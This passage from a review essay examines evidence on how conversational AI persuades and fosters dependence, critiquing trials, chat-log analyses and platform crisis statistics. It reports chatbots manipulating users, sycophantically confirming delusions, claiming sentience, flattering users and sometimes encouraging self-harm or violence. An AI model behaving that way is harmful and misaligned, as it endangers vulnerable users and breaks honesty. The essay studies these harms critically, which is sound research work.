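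These results could be due to chance. Besides the type of adviser, the model includes 27 coefficients for each kind of scenario, or 54 in total. If none of these factors mattered, about three would still be expected to fall below P = 0.05. Only two did: self-esteem and a trait called normative commitment, which went with better emotional decisions.

A more basic problem is that the model tests whether people with low self-esteem make worse decisions overall, not whether the manipulative adviser affects them more. The invented figures below show the difference.

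| | Harmful shifts with neutral adviser | Harmful shifts with manipulative adviser | Effect of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low self-esteem | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| High self-esteem | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

People with low self-esteem do worse with both advisers here, so self-esteem predicts harmful shifts. But manipulation adds 30 points in both groups, so self-esteem isn't an effect modifier. To detect one, the researchers would need a model such as

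*Y* = β₀ + β₁*M* + β₂*E* + β₃(*M* × *E*),

where *Y* is the decision score, *M* is 1 for the manipulative adviser and 0 for the neutral one, and *E* is self-esteem. β₂ describes how self-esteem relates to decisions with the neutral adviser, and β₃ describes how the effect of manipulation changes with self-esteem. Sabour and colleagues' model has no term like β₃.

The researchers could compare participants with low and high self-esteem, but their sample is probably too small for the comparison to reveal much. The manipulative adviser's 33-point effect on financial decisions has a margin of error of at least 12 points either way. If the researchers split the participants into halves by self-esteem, the margin on the difference between the halves' effects would be about twice as large, or 24 points. The effect could be 20 points in one half and 40 in the other without the study reliably detecting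 the difference.

A larger study that still screened out people with depression couldn't show how easily they are manipulated. If susceptibility rose with depressive symptoms among healthy adults, that trend might continue, level off or become much steeper among people with depression.

Jones and colleagues found that a questionnaire designed to measure general susceptibility to persuasion predicted only weakly and inconsistently whom the AI would persuade. Knowing about the subject didn't protect people, but a high need for cognition, which means enjoying effortful thought, did. Exhaustion or depression might well make people less willing to think hard, which would make this finding relevant to the excluded groups, but that is a guess. If a questionnaire designed to predict who is persuadable can barely do so, a psychiatric diagnosis may not do much better.

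### Evidence that people respond alike

Research on political persuasion gives some reason to doubt that groups differ much in how easily they are persuaded. In 2020, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck published results from 59 randomized experiments on political advertising. The paper's title describes the effects as small "regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver". If that holds for chatbots, excluding vulnerable people wouldn't change the estimate much.

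When effects are small, differences between groups are hard to detect. If an advert moves most people by one point and a vulnerable group by two, researchers would need a very large sample to notice the difference, and could reasonably call both effects small. If a chatbot moved most people by 14 points and a vulnerable group by 28, the difference would be much easier to detect, and it would be hard to call either effect small.

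*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which adults recruited through Prolific discussed British policy questions with an AI or with a human persuader, such as a crowd worker or a champion debater. The AI moved their agreement by 13.9 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat, and did better than every type of human persuader. The researchers divided the participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological characteristics, producing 49 subgroups. The AI's advantage over humans was significant in 45 of them, and ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points.

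That figure measures the gap between AI and human persuaders, not the AI's total effect on each subgroup. Suppose AI moves most people by 14 points and humans move them by 8, a gap of 6. If isolated people move 6 points further whoever is talking to them, the figures become 20 and 14, and the gap is still 6. Comparing the gaps wouldn't show that the AI affects isolated people much more strongly.

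The result counts against the version of the premise in which isolated people are twice as responsive to every persuader. If they were, the figures would be 28 and 16, and that gap of 12 is larger than the gap in any of the 49 subgroups. So among adults who sign up for paid studies, it seems unlikely that any of the characteristics tested doubles a person's response to political persuasion in general.

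Only two of the 14 characteristics significantly changed the AI's advantage. It was larger among people who initially supported the policy less, whose views also had more room to shift, and among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 for the better informed). Knowledge of the issue isn't obviously connected to being lonely or in crisis, though it may well be lower among teenagers. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that people who wouldn't choose to take part in such conversations may respond differently. That group includes most of the excluded people discussed here, and the study admitted nobody under 18.

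### From policy arguments to emotional dependence

Even if AI changed everyone's policy opinions equally, its emotional effects could still vary widely between people, because they seem to arise in a different way. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI apparently outperformed human debaters by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12, and its advantage over the best-prepared debaters disappeared. Across the experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. A stream of claims about policy plausibly affects lonely and sociable readers in much the same way.

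People can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot without it making any claims. The two chatbots in the study by Kim and colleagues gave similar advice in about the same number of words, and differed mainly in whether they offered a relationship. Adolescents with poorer relationships and more anxiety were the ones drawn to the chatbot that did.

To test the effect of subject matter, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British policy with an AI every weekday for four weeks. On 100-point scales, people in the emotional conversations relied on the AI 8.6 points more and were 6.7 points more comfortable disclosing personal information, but rated it 4.3 points less helpful. Some of the difference in reliance may come from how it was measured. One part of the measure was wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and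 people who had been talking about their problems would naturally score higher on that. But because they relied on the AI more while finding it less helpful, they were presumably getting something from it other than good arguments.

Reliance also matters because someone who relies on a chatbot keeps going back to it, whereas most of the AI's effect on policy opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again months later. Results from ordinary adults are a reasonable first guess at how far an AI can move a lonely adult's view of a policy. They are little help in predicting whether that person will come to depend on the AI, or what it could persuade them to do once they do.

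## What does repeated exposure change?

Hardly anyone comes to depend on a chatbot within an hour, so a single session can't show what an AI could do to someone who depends on it. A few trials have kept people talking to a chatbot for three or four weeks. Most measured attachment, mood and loneliness rather than persuasion, so they provide much more evidence about how a person's relationship with an AI develops than about whether the person becomes easier to manipulate.

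### A month with a warmer or colder AI

The largest of these trials, by Kirk and colleagues, lasted four weeks, and 2,028 people signed up for it. The researchers compared emotional with political topics and varied how hard the AI tried to form a relationship in daily conversations of five to ten minutes. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and life experiences, and confided in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

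The researchers controlled this with a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the team found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking. Adding a multiple of that direction, written λ, makes the model warmer, and subtracting it makes the model colder. Each participant got one of five versions between λ = −1 and λ = +1. In tests with simulated requests such as "act more like a tool", the steered model hardly changed its manner, whereas models that had only been told how to behave often did. But steering also affected sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. At settings slightly beyond those in the trial, the warmest version scored 89% on a sycophancy test and the coldest scored 37%. Some of the effects attributed to warmth may therefore come from the model agreeing with users more.

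Participants had to be UK citizens aged 18 or over, and the researchers recruited them through Prolific to match the census on age, gender and race. They turned away people who failed attention or engagement checks, but the Methods list no health screen. The sample therefore probably includes many depressed and lonely adults. The researchers could identify them, because everyone filled in questionnaires on depression, anxiety and loneliness at the start. But the main results average over all participants, so they don't show whether the lonely ones became more attached than the rest.

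Over the month, some effects shrank while others grew. The table gives differences in points on 100-point scales. "Warm" combines the two versions with positive λ, and "cold" the two with negative λ.

| Outcome | Comparison | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| How engaging people found the AI | Warm against cold | 11 | 4 |
| Reliance on the AI | Emotional against political topics | 7.2 | 10.1 |
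| Comfort with disclosing personal information | Emotional against political topics | 4.2 | 9.3 |

A one-session study would have overestimated the lasting appeal of a warm AI and underestimated how much people come to rely on one that discusses their problems. Leaving out time can therefore bias estimates in either direction. Not every outcome keeps changing, though. People saw the warm AI as 14 points closer to a friend than the cold one, and that difference had formed by the end of the first week.

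About half of the loss of appeal came from people getting used to the warm versions, and the rest from people growing to like the cold ones. Yet people who talked to a warm AI were 6 points sadder each week when their conversations ended, a measure Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with warmer ones (P = 0.045), while people felt less and less understood by the AI. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern known from research on addiction, in which people keep seeking something they enjoy less and less.

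The rise in distress is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because most of it came in the final week. Participants rated how sad they were that their conversations were "finished this week", and in the last week the conversations were finished for good. The jump may reflect the approaching end of the study more than steadily growing attachment. The average difference of 6 points between the warm and cold groups doesn't have this problem, since both faced the same ending.

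The AI's memory of earlier conversations had surprisingly few effects on attachment. Half of the participants had an AI that received summaries of those conversations, and they clearly noticed, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 compared with 33 in the other group. Attachment seems to grow without memory, but an AI that knows a user's history might still be better at manipulating them, since it would know which arguments to use.

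### What one session did not produce

Kirk and colleagues ran a second study in which 1,506 people talked to the AI in only one session and answered further questions roughly a month later. Comparing the two studies could reveal effects that appear only with repetition.

After a month of conversations, people with a warm AI were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship than people with a cold one. They also rated AI 4.9 points higher on questions about whether it is truly conscious and has feelings. In the single-session study, these differences were 1.3 and 0.9 points, and neither was significant. A single session also had no detectable effect on emotional health. After a month, people who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the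 AI only once, so the conversations may have failed to help them rather than harmed them.

Within each study, the researchers randomly assigned people to a warm or cold AI, so each of these differences is a fair test of warmth. But they didn't randomly assign people to one session or many. Although both groups came from the same pool, people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may be keener on AI, or have more free time, than people who sign up for a single session. The groups also answered the questions on companionship and consciousness at different times. The repeated group answered straight after their last conversation, while the single-session group answered a month after theirs, when any effect of that session might have worn off.

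It is also statistically uncertain whether the companionship effect after a month differed from the effect after one session, even though only the first was significant. The two effects differ by 4.5 points, and a rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of nearly 5 points on that difference.

A test of behaviour avoids the timing problem. At the end of the conversations in each study, participants learned that the servers would be shut down, and could either say goodbye to their AI or leave at once. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. After a month, 44% chose to say goodbye. The odds were twice as high as after one session, which implies that about 28% did so in the single-session study. Kirk and colleagues didn't run a randomised comparison of one session with twenty, though it might well find the same thing.

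### The dependency profile

Averages can hide a minority who respond badly, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated how each participant's liking for the AI and distress at parting from it changed over the month. They grouped participants by whether each measure rose or fell.

| | Distress rising | Distress falling |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rising | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking falling | 23.0% | 18.1% |

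The 23.0% who liked the AI less but were sadder to leave it show what Kirk and colleagues describe as signals of dependency formation. They also report a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed for one more to show this pattern. It was 23 for a warm AI compared with a cold one, 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones, and 11 for a warm AI and emotional topics together compared with neither.

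These figures correspond to differences of about 4 and 9 percentage points. Together with the published odds ratios, they imply that the profile appeared in roughly 27% of people who discussed their feelings with a warm AI and 18% of those who discussed British policy with a cold one. It is unlikely that 18% of the second group were becoming dependent on the AI. The classification counts the direction of a trend, however slight, so someone whose liking fell by a point while their distress rose by a point has the same profile as someone who can't sleep without the chatbot. The final-week jump in distress will also have given more people this profile. The 9-point difference is therefore more informative than the 23%, though it reflects early warning signs rather than clinical dependence.

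In the trial, Kirk and colleagues also collected data that could show whether growing attachment makes people easier to influence, but they left the results for another paper. Every week, participants discussed a moral dilemma with the AI and, separately, whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity.

### Two trials of daily use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. On average, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that holidays or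 the season could explain both changes.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum, so something else, such as a bad week at work, could have made them both lonelier and more talkative. The researchers also first measured dependence after a week of use, so they couldn't detect any that developed during that week.

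In this trial, personal conversations led to slightly less emotional dependence than open-ended ones for a given amount of use. Kirk and colleagues found more reliance after emotional conversations, but they compared those with policy debates, which mostly don't let people talk about their problems the way open-ended conversations do. Fang and colleagues also gave the personal group a set question each day, such as what they were most grateful for, which is quite different from confiding in a companion.

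The trial of Replika and word games described earlier did have a group without a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) checked daily screenshots to confirm that participants kept up their ten minutes a day, and 85% completed the trial. Four weeks later, 22% of those in the chatbot group who answered a follow-up had continued using Replika, while 62% of the other group had continued playing word games. This is evidence against the idea that anyone who tries a companion app becomes dependent on it. But people who seek out such an app may respond quite differently from people assigned to it.

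Guingrich and Graziano also compared a more vulnerable group of 31 chatbot users with a less vulnerable group of 47, based on mental health conditions, loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism and social health. The more vulnerable group did not report that the chatbot had affected their relationships more. But with groups this small, the study was likely to detect only a large difference, of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. Participants also judged these effects themselves, and someone who is gradually withdrawing from friends may judge them badly.

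The length of a study can change what it finds. Chatbot users wanted company and support more than word-game players did after one week and after two, but not after three. If the trial had stopped on day 14, it would have found an effect that was gone a week later. The researchers compared several outcomes, though, so chance may have played a part in this one.

### How quickly persuasion fades

If the effect of each conversation wore off before the next, repetition would add little. Hackenburg and colleagues provide the longest follow-up. In September 2026, 2,782 of their participants rated their policy views again, a median of ten months after the conversation. The effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14% of it remained. The margin of error on the later figure runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so retention could be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. The effect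 of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. In a separate experiment on charity, the AI had raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21p, but participants who received a new bonus four and a half months later did not give a detectably larger share of it.

More of the effect remains at shorter follow-ups. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. If opinions kept losing the same proportion every month, 40% retention after one month would leave about 0.01% after ten. Hackenburg and colleagues found that far more remained. The comparison is loose because the two projects used different AI models, but it suggests that much of a shift in opinion disappears within weeks and a small remainder lasts a long time.

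Some effects show no sign of fading over two weeks. The moral judgements in the study by Teng and colleagues are one example, from a small sample. In a larger study, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026), 400 people talked to an AI either about intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong, or about something unrelated. The conversation about humility raised scores by 0.19 points on a seven-point scale. The difference was the same 14 days later, though given the margin of error, up to about half of it could have been lost. The AI asked people to reason about their own views rather than manipulating them, which may be why the change lasted.

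Retention therefore depends on what the AI changed, and probably on how it did so. A retention figure for policy opinions can't be applied to, say, the belief that one's family can't be trusted.

### A toy model of accumulation

A deliberately simple model shows why these numbers matter. Suppose that every session shifts a person by 10 points, and that a share *r* of whatever shift they have survives until the next session. After two sessions, the total is the new 10 points plus what remains of the first 10, or 10 + 10*r*. After *n* sessions it is

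10(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹) = 10(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*).

The total approaches 25 points if *r* = 0.6, but only 11.6 if *r* = 0.14. At the lower value, the second session adds almost all of the increase that repetition can produce.

The assumption that every session adds the same amount is doubtful, since people may tire of hearing the same case. In the last row of the table, each session adds 80% of what the previous one added. The total peaks at the third session and then falls, because each later session adds less than what fades from the earlier ones.

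| Assumptions | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 5 | Session 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.6, equal gains | 10 | 16 | 19.6 | 23.1 | 25.0 |
| *r* = 0.14, equal gains | 10 | 11.4 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| *r* = 0.6, shrinking gains | 10 | 14 | 14.8 | 12.5 | 0.6 |

All three rows begin with the same 10-point shift, so an experiment with one session and no follow-up can't distinguish between them. By session 20, however, one person has shifted by 25 points and another by less than one.

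Gains could also grow with each session, because someone who has come to trust the AI may question it less, and someone who confides in it gives it more personal information to use. If each session added 10% more than the last, with *r* = 0.6, the total after five sessions would be about 31 points. Kirk and colleagues found that people became steadily more willing to disclose personal information in emotional conversations. That is a reason to take this possibility seriously, but it isn't evidence that persuasion grew.

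The value of *r* depends on the gap between sessions, so a figure from a follow-up study only fits sessions spaced as far apart as the follow-up. Retention of 14% after ten months is the right value for someone who talks to the AI every ten months. For someone who talks to it every night, *r* is the share of the shift that remains the next evening, which must be much higher. If opinions faded at a constant rate and 40% of a shift remained after a month, about 81% would remain after a week and 97% after a day. If each session also added the same amount, weekly sessions would approach a total of 52 points and daily sessions about 330, on a 100-point scale. The daily total is impossible, so with daily use either the gains shrink or much of the shift fades overnight.

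Even two sessions would help a lot. Researchers could measure people's views just before and just after a second conversation on the same subject, and do the same in a control group. The first measurement would give *r*, and the change between the two would show whether the second session added as much as the first. In the table's three cases, the shift just before the second session would be 6, 1.4 and 6 points, and the second session would add 10, 10 and 8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues call for tests of whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. They let people take part several times, but each session within a study covered a different issue.

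The closest thing to such an experiment is the *Talk2AI* dataset (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026). 770 Italian adults each had four weekly conversations, always with the same AI model and about the same topic: climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each one, participants rated how far it had changed their opinion and how convinced they still were of their initial arguments. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep instead of donating to a relevant charity. The paper describes the data but doesn't analyse persuasion.

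Other researchers can use these ratings to look for shrinking gains, but they will struggle to estimate *r*. Participants didn't rate their opinion before each conversation, so there is no direct measure of how much of any earlier change had faded during the week. The paper also describes no group that went without AI. The models had no position to promote and were instructed to point out fallacies and keep to the subject, while the interface encouraged participants to argue back. These conversations were quite unlike those with a chatbot that has a hidden goal.

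Dropout is another problem. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations, and 770 passed the quality checks. People who disliked the conversations, or who were having a terrible month, probably left first. Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of those who started. But any long study gives people more chances to leave, so a study designed to measure long-term exposure can easily lose more of the vulnerable people this research already misses.

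### Four weeks and ordinary use

Participants in these four-week trials had only a few hours of exposure. Kirk and colleagues' participants spent between 100 and 200 minutes in their daily conversations over the month. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours in total, and the Replika trial required three and a half hours. Someone who uses a chatbot for 15 minutes a day passes the average total in Fang and colleagues' trial in ten days and reaches about 90 hours in a year. A teenager who talks to an AI companion for an hour every night reaches about 90 hours in three months.

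Voluntary use does last. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Of those 439, 331 (about three-quarters) were still using it. The number of these continuing users who described their chatbots in terms of companionship had risen from 173 to 217. The most intensive users at the start were more likely to have continued, and a year later they also used the app more for companionship and told it more about themselves.

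Sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to less time spent with other people in person. The study can't establish that the app lowered well-being, because unhappy people may use it more. It is also unclear what happened to the 743 people who didn't answer the second survey. The finding that use persists is firmer, and it means that a month covers only the start of many people's use.

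Trends from a four-week trial aren't a reliable guide to longer exposure. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found the warm AI more engaging than the cold one, but the gap was shrinking by about 0.36 points a session and stood at 4 points when the trial ended. If it had kept shrinking at that rate, it would have vanished after another 11 weekdays, and by the third month people would have found the cold AI clearly more engaging. It could equally have levelled off at 3 points, since the last few weeks of data fit both patterns. Some of the reported individual crises built up over months, longer than the trial lasted.

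In the trials, researchers also set the number of conversations and paid people to turn up. Outside a trial, someone who becomes attached to a chatbot can talk to it more, which may deepen the attachment, while someone who gets bored stops. In the toy model, the number of sessions would then depend on the effect of the earlier ones. A trial with a fixed schedule can measure the effect of a given amount of exposure, but not how much exposure a susceptible person would choose.

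Nobody is likely to fund a randomised trial that lasts for years, but researchers can instead recruit people who have already used AI for years and have them stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 ChatGPT users, whom they randomly assigned to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. The benefit was larger for people with older accounts, but it didn't depend on daily minutes of use. Early adopters differ from later ones in many ways, so this doesn't prove that years of use have a cumulative effect, but a trial with new users couldn't have detected the pattern.

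Researchers could use the same design to test influence by asking long-term users about a subject they often discuss with a chatbot, removing the chatbot for two weeks, and seeing whether their views drift back. This design would still miss some of the people who matter most. Zhao and colleagues' participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and anyone who couldn't face two weeks without their chatbot would have turned the offer down.

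## What do chat logs and reported cases add?

People who would never join a trial, or would refuse to give up their chatbot for one, still leave a record of their conversations. These records cover some of what experiments miss, including people in crisis and use that lasts for years. But nobody randomly assigned these people to use a chatbot or go without one, which limits what the records can show about causes.

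### A week of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for disempowerment, which overlaps with manipulation. A conversation disempowers someone if it leaves them with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't their own, or acting against their own values. An AI can disempower a user without any goal of its own, just by agreeing when the user is wrong.

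A transcript rarely shows what the user did after closing the window. The researchers therefore mostly rated disempowerment potential, meaning whether the conversation was of a kind that could disempower the user. They rated "reality distortion potential" as severe, for example, if Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. These ratings are closer to measuring propensity than efficacy, though some also depend on what the user does, such as handing over decisions.

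A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations that were irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on four-level scales from "none" to "severe". It also rated four "amplifying factors" that the researchers expected to accompany disempowerment: the user's vulnerability, attachment to the AI, reliance on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority. In a validation set, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. This test is lenient because it counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate", and the main published rates cover only severe cases.

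The rates for attachment, reliance and authority below are the ones that The Decoder reported.

| Rated as severe | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Vulnerability | About 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating the AI as an authority | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe vulnerability means something like an acute crisis or an imminent threat to the user's safety. At a rate of 1 in 300, the sample contains about 5,000 such conversations, though several may come from the same person.

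The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it, and most still held it. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking an AI's advice may never go back and tell it.

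### Vulnerability, attachment and reliance

Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations that scored higher on vulnerability, attachment, reliance or authority, with few exceptions. Among conversations with at least moderate potential, signs of actual disempowerment also became more common as these scores rose, most strongly for authority and attachment.

We would expect this pattern if vulnerable people were easier to mislead, but it could also arise if they weren't, because the same model rated both vulnerability and distortion from the same transcript, using overlapping definitions. If a user believes that the government is following them and Claude agrees, Opus should rate the user as vulnerable and the conversation as severely distorting.

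Moderate or severe disempowerment potential also varied by topic, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. People in distress presumably ask about relationships more often than about software, and the comparison pools all topics. Vulnerable people might therefore have more of the risky conversations without being easier to sway in each one.

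The transcripts are more informative about how beliefs become distorted. Claude seldom invented falsehoods. Far more often, it enthusiastically confirmed what the user already suspected, and the user built on that and returned for more confirmation. In most groups of similar conversations, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. This is very different from how the chatbots with hidden goals behaved in the experiments.

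In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So a company that relied on complaints to find this problem would miss much of it.

In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether Claude changed, users became more open about their problems, or more vulnerable people began leaving ratings. They also can't follow anyone over time, because they analysed each conversation separately. Someone who returned every night for a year would appear in the main sample only as a few unconnected conversations from one week in December.

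### Nineteen people's histories

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied much longer records, from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The team found them through an advertised survey, referrals from journalists, and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The team excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions, so all 19 people's logs contain such evidence by design.

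The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages, slightly more than the about ten in DeepMind's minimum of five exchanges. But ten of the 19 people had at least one conversation of more than 1,000 messages, and the longest had 5,067.

For the 11 people whose logs included dates, the first and last messages were between 346 and 1,006 days apart, with a median of 583. The heaviest user exchanged 121,415 messages with chatbots over 583 days, or about 208 a day counting both sides. No experiment described so far comes close to this much exposure. But these spans include any ordinary use before the delusions began, so they don't show how long a delusion takes to develop.

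The researchers drew up a list of 28 behaviours and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check the messages for them. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. It also found that the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%. One person came to believe they could travel faster than light, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another began by writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character the chatbot was playing.

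These percentages are rough. When the researchers checked Gemini's labels on a random sample of messages, they agreed with only 19 of the 49 positive labels. Two of the 19 people account for 48% of all the messages, so any figure that pools the messages depends heavily on those two.

Two researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent, so those counts contain fewer false alarms. They confirmed that 69 messages expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. One of the 19 people died by suicide.

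The researchers also confirmed 82 messages about violence towards others. The paper says in one place that chatbots encouraged the violent thoughts in 33.3% of cases, and in another that they encouraged or facilitated violence in 17%. The lower figure may be a mistake, since chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases.

Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. A chatbot's affection may keep people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have invited the affection and would have kept talking anyway. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, which fits both explanations.

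The biggest gap in this study is that it doesn't include the total number of people with similar chat histories. Others may have exchanged just as many messages with the same chatbots without coming to harm, and they would have had no reason to contact the researchers. The 19 cases would be 1.9% of the total if 1,000 people had histories like these, but 0.0019% if a million did. Either rate would be higher if some of the people harmed never came forward. The logs also provide little information about age, because only four people gave theirs, and all were adults.

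### How many users are in crisis?

A company that runs a chatbot knows how many people use it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seem to have a heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some people show more than one of these signs, so the shares can't be added together.

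ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so a share of 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that weekly users had passed 900 million by February 2026, but the company gave no new shares. If the share was still 0.15%, the number would have risen to 1.35 million.

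Because these shares are so small, dropping the health screens would achieve little. If DeepMind had drawn its 10,101 participants at random from ChatGPT's weekly users, only about seven would have been showing signs of psychosis or mania. To get 500 such people, it would have needed more than 700,000 participants.

A weekly share doesn't measure how many people are affected over a year. If the same 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the annual total would be 1.2 million, but if many of them recovered and others took their place, it would be far higher. The difference matters for studying long-term exposure because a person who talks to ChatGPT through a year-long crisis has a very different experience from someone who does so for one bad week.

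### Teenagers

OpenAI also reports that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% talk to it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). But a teenager who does talk to it for that long gets more exposure in one sitting than the average participant in Fang and colleagues' trial got in four weeks. The figures cover only ChatGPT, so they leave out time spent with companion apps.

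OpenAI also said that in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes. Without a comparison group of similar teenagers who saw no reminder, this doesn't show that reminders work, since many conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway.

Lawsuits provide a little more information about age. In August 2025, a California family sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. Moore and colleagues also mention a 14-year-old user of Character.AI whose mother sued after his death. The chatbots' role in these deaths is only alleged, and OpenAI cautions that initial filings often omit relevant facts.

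### False alarms

All the platform figures depend on software that detects rare events, and when an event is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false detections than real ones. Suppose 0.1% of a million users, or 1,000 people, are in crisis, and a classifier correctly flags 900 of them. The table shows the results at three false-positive rates, meaning the share of the other 999,000 users whom the classifier flags by mistake.

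| False-positive rate | False alarms | Total flagged | Share of flagged users who are in crisis | Apparent prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8% | 1.09% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,899 | 47% | 0.19% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1,000 | 90% | 0.10% |

A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary users would make the problem look 11 times as common as it is. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% instead, the false alarms would happen to cancel out the 100 people in crisis it misses.

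Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates. If *a* is the apparent prevalence, *s* the share of real cases that the classifier catches and *f* the false-positive rate, then the true prevalence is

(*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the second row, this gives (0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or about 0.1%, which is the correct value. But the answer is very sensitive to *f*. If the false-positive rate were 0.15% instead of 0.1%, the same 1,899 flags would imply a true prevalence of only 0.04%. To tell these two false-positive rates apart, researchers would need to check the classifier against human judgements of roughly 15,000 ordinary users.

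OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change materially, but its announcement gives no error rates for the classifier. If the 0.07% for psychosis and mania is simply the share of users flagged, the false-positive rate can't be higher than 0.07%. A rate of 0.035% would mean that about half of the flagged users were false alarms, which would lower the estimate from 560,000 people a week to about 280,000.

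Classifiers probably also miss some cases. OpenAI has said that some harmful content gets past its safeguards, usually because a classifier underestimates how severe it is. The first filter Sharma and colleagues used lost slightly more than 10% of the conversations it should have kept. Classifiers also can't detect a crisis that the user never mentions.

### Which came first?

Even a perfect count of people in crisis would not show how many of them a chatbot had harmed, because distress may itself lead people to use chatbots. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Someone like her could pass a health screen by saying nothing, while a platform's classifier might well find her. But telling ChatGPT about these thoughts doesn't show that it caused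 them.

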